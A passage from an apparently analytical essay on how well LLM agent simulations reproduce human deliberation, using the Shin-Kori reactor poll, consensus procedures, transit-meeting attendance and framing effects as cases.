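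On six of seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's groups ended with similar positions whether all, half or none of the agents initially supported a position. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses a related control for debates with right and wrong answers, asking an agent to reconsider without seeing its peers' answers. Such a control is easy to run, and any study that attributes a change of opinion to discussion should include one.

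### The Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues also compared agents with real citizens. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then held discussions in groups of six.

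The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| Group | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
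| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel's share barely changed during its final discussions, from 59.3% to 59.2%. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, and four already had that majority before the discussion began. The other two, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen, lost a majority for resuming during the discussion, but both also lost it in the monologues.

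The models weren't ignorant of the outcome. When the researchers asked without a persona, all six knew that the real panel had recommended resuming.

The panel's flat result hides a lot of movement because the percentages exclude undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. Across the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) quotes the head of the commission that ran the poll as saying that many people in their twenties and thirties changed their views. A simulation in which nobody changed their views would match the flat result but miss most of this movement.

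When agents could choose "undecided", some models came close to one of the panel's figures, but none matched the whole pattern. GPT-4.1 mini began with 37% undecided, almost the same as the panel, but ended with 9%.

The simulation also involved much less information and discussion than the real process, which lasted 33 days according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation. The citizens received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, then spent the last three days at a forum, where they discussed the issue in groups of nine or ten and questioned both sides' representatives. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and spoke three times. The comparison shows that realistic profiles and plausible discussion aren't enough to reproduce such a poll, but it doesn't prove that agents can never do so, since they might have reached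 a different result with better materials.

The citizens voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors, but 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power. A choice between resuming and halting construction leaves out the second result.

### Consensus by procedure

A designer can make simulated stakeholders agree by changing how they vote. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had three agents debate five ethical dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at a drug company. The agents played the person making the decision, the person most affected and a third party. The study compared four procedures.

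| Procedure | Debates with full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents can propose new actions, and a moderator looks for a synthesis | 9% |
| The moderator presents a synthesis, and agents accept it, ask for changes or reject it | 0% |
| The moderator adds the requested changes, and agents vote to accept or reject | 95% |

The 0% overstates the failure, because no agent rejected the synthesis outright. Each wanted a different change. The final procedure includes those changes and also removes the option to ask for more, and either step could have caused the rise to 95%. The researchers could separate the two effects by holding the same accept-or-reject vote on the original synthesis.

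The 95% is also based only on the 82 debates that reached the final vote, 78 of which ended in full consensus. The other 18 of the 100 planned debates never produced a synthesis to vote on, so this procedure produced full consensus in 78% of the planned debates.

Procedures matter for people too, but these agents, unlike real parties, had no members to consult and did not have to live with the agreement. Cooper and Velásquez warn that convergence of this kind "is not stakeholder consent". The four rejections among 246 final votes may be more useful than the acceptances, because they came from debates where satisfying one party directly harmed another.

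### Who attends a transit meeting

Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, make a more modest claim for their simulation of public meetings about bus routes. They describe its goal as "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism", which means they change one part of a model and see how much the result changes, without claiming that real people would behave the same way.

The experiment varied who attended planning meetings while keeping the road network, travel demand and route-planning software the same. Eight people from a simulated population of 64 attended each meeting. Some meetings were representative, while others over-represented groups such as affluent older residents, car owners or people who depend on buses. A planning agent proposed routes, the attendees criticised them and voted, and the agent revised its plan for up to eight rounds.

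Attendance had no statistically significant effect on overall costs or service. Cho and Wu suggest that a well-designed process can make outcomes depend less on who turns up. But their agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and in Jang and colleagues' surveys this model reversed the direction of 69 of 110 differences between demographic groups and matched only 29. Its personas within a demographic group were even more alike than GPT-6 Sol's. If simulated car owners and bus passengers don't differ as real ones do, changing the mix of attendees may have little effect for that reason alone. Ten runs per meeting type may also be too few to detect a modest effect.

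Another of their results depends less on realistic agents. A plan passed only if the average vote was at least 0.55 out of 1, no more than 20% of travel demand went unserved, and differences between groups stayed within set limits. At least 90% of runs passed on a network with 15 stops, but only 20% to 50% passed on one with 30 stops. The starting plan for the larger network failed before any discussion because it left 22.7% of demand unserved. An agency could learn from this that a threshold suited to a small town may block many plans in a larger one.

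### Sensitivity to framing

Deliberation might reduce framing effects, since people who discuss a problem can notice what its description leaves out, but the simulations don't yet show that agents notice these omissions.

Some results are fairly robust to wording. Andric's ledger worked with or without the vocabulary of concessions. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), a change of framing raised the share of cases with a named protagonist from 43.5% to 79.9% but had no detectable effect on the outcome (win rates were 13.5% and 14.9%). The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about $5.66 a game.

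Jang and colleagues found much larger effects. Adding one line that reminded agents which side they supported cut the share of GPT-6 Sol agents who changed sides from 48% to zero. In another test, agents received an argument against their own position, with different labels for its source. Among GPT-6 Sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as coming from their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. It is hard to see why attributing an argument to an expert should make it less than half as persuasive as leaving it unlabelled, though a sensible listener might trust an expert more than another participant.

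Renaming the Shin-Kori reactors changed the final share in favor of resuming construction by 26 percentage points with GPT-6 Luna and by less than 1 point with DeepSeek and Qwen. The new version kept the main arguments and figures but also removed the date and some place names, so the wording was not the only thing that changed.

Personas also affect the results of negotiations. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers prompted to be angry rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers reached more deals but often on worse terms. Anger can have similar effects on people, so this isn't necessarily an error, but it means the designer's choice of emotion partly determines the outcome.

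Framing can greatly affect private choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting dilemma without communication. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. No study here tests whether discussion would narrow such a gap. An experimenter could give agents the dilemma under both descriptions and record their choices after a discussion, after a private monologue, and with neither. Deliberation would have an advantage over private choice only if the gap shrank more after the discussion than after the monologue.

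Until someone finds such an advantage, there is no good reason to think that simulated deliberation depends less on framing than games do. Deliberation also gives the designer more to frame, including the notes agents keep, the labels on their arguments and the final vote.

### What simulated talks are good for now

These results rule out using a simulated panel to forecast what a real one will decide, at least without evidence from comparable human panels. Simulations can still be useful for testing a procedure, as Cho and Wu do with their thresholds, and for preparing AI agents that will negotiate on someone's behalf. An agent's owner would want to know, for example, that it closes deals only when it keeps a ledger.

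Jang and colleagues see more promise in using the discussions to find arguments. By the end, about three quarters of GPT-6 Sol's agents gave reasons for both sides. The researchers couldn't check whether real Koreans would give the same reasons, because the surveys recorded only opinions. How much the discussion adds is also unclear, since statements in the sealed monologues were at least as well justified. An organiser looking for missing arguments could first ask a single model to argue each side, and add a simulated discussion only if it produces arguments the model missed.
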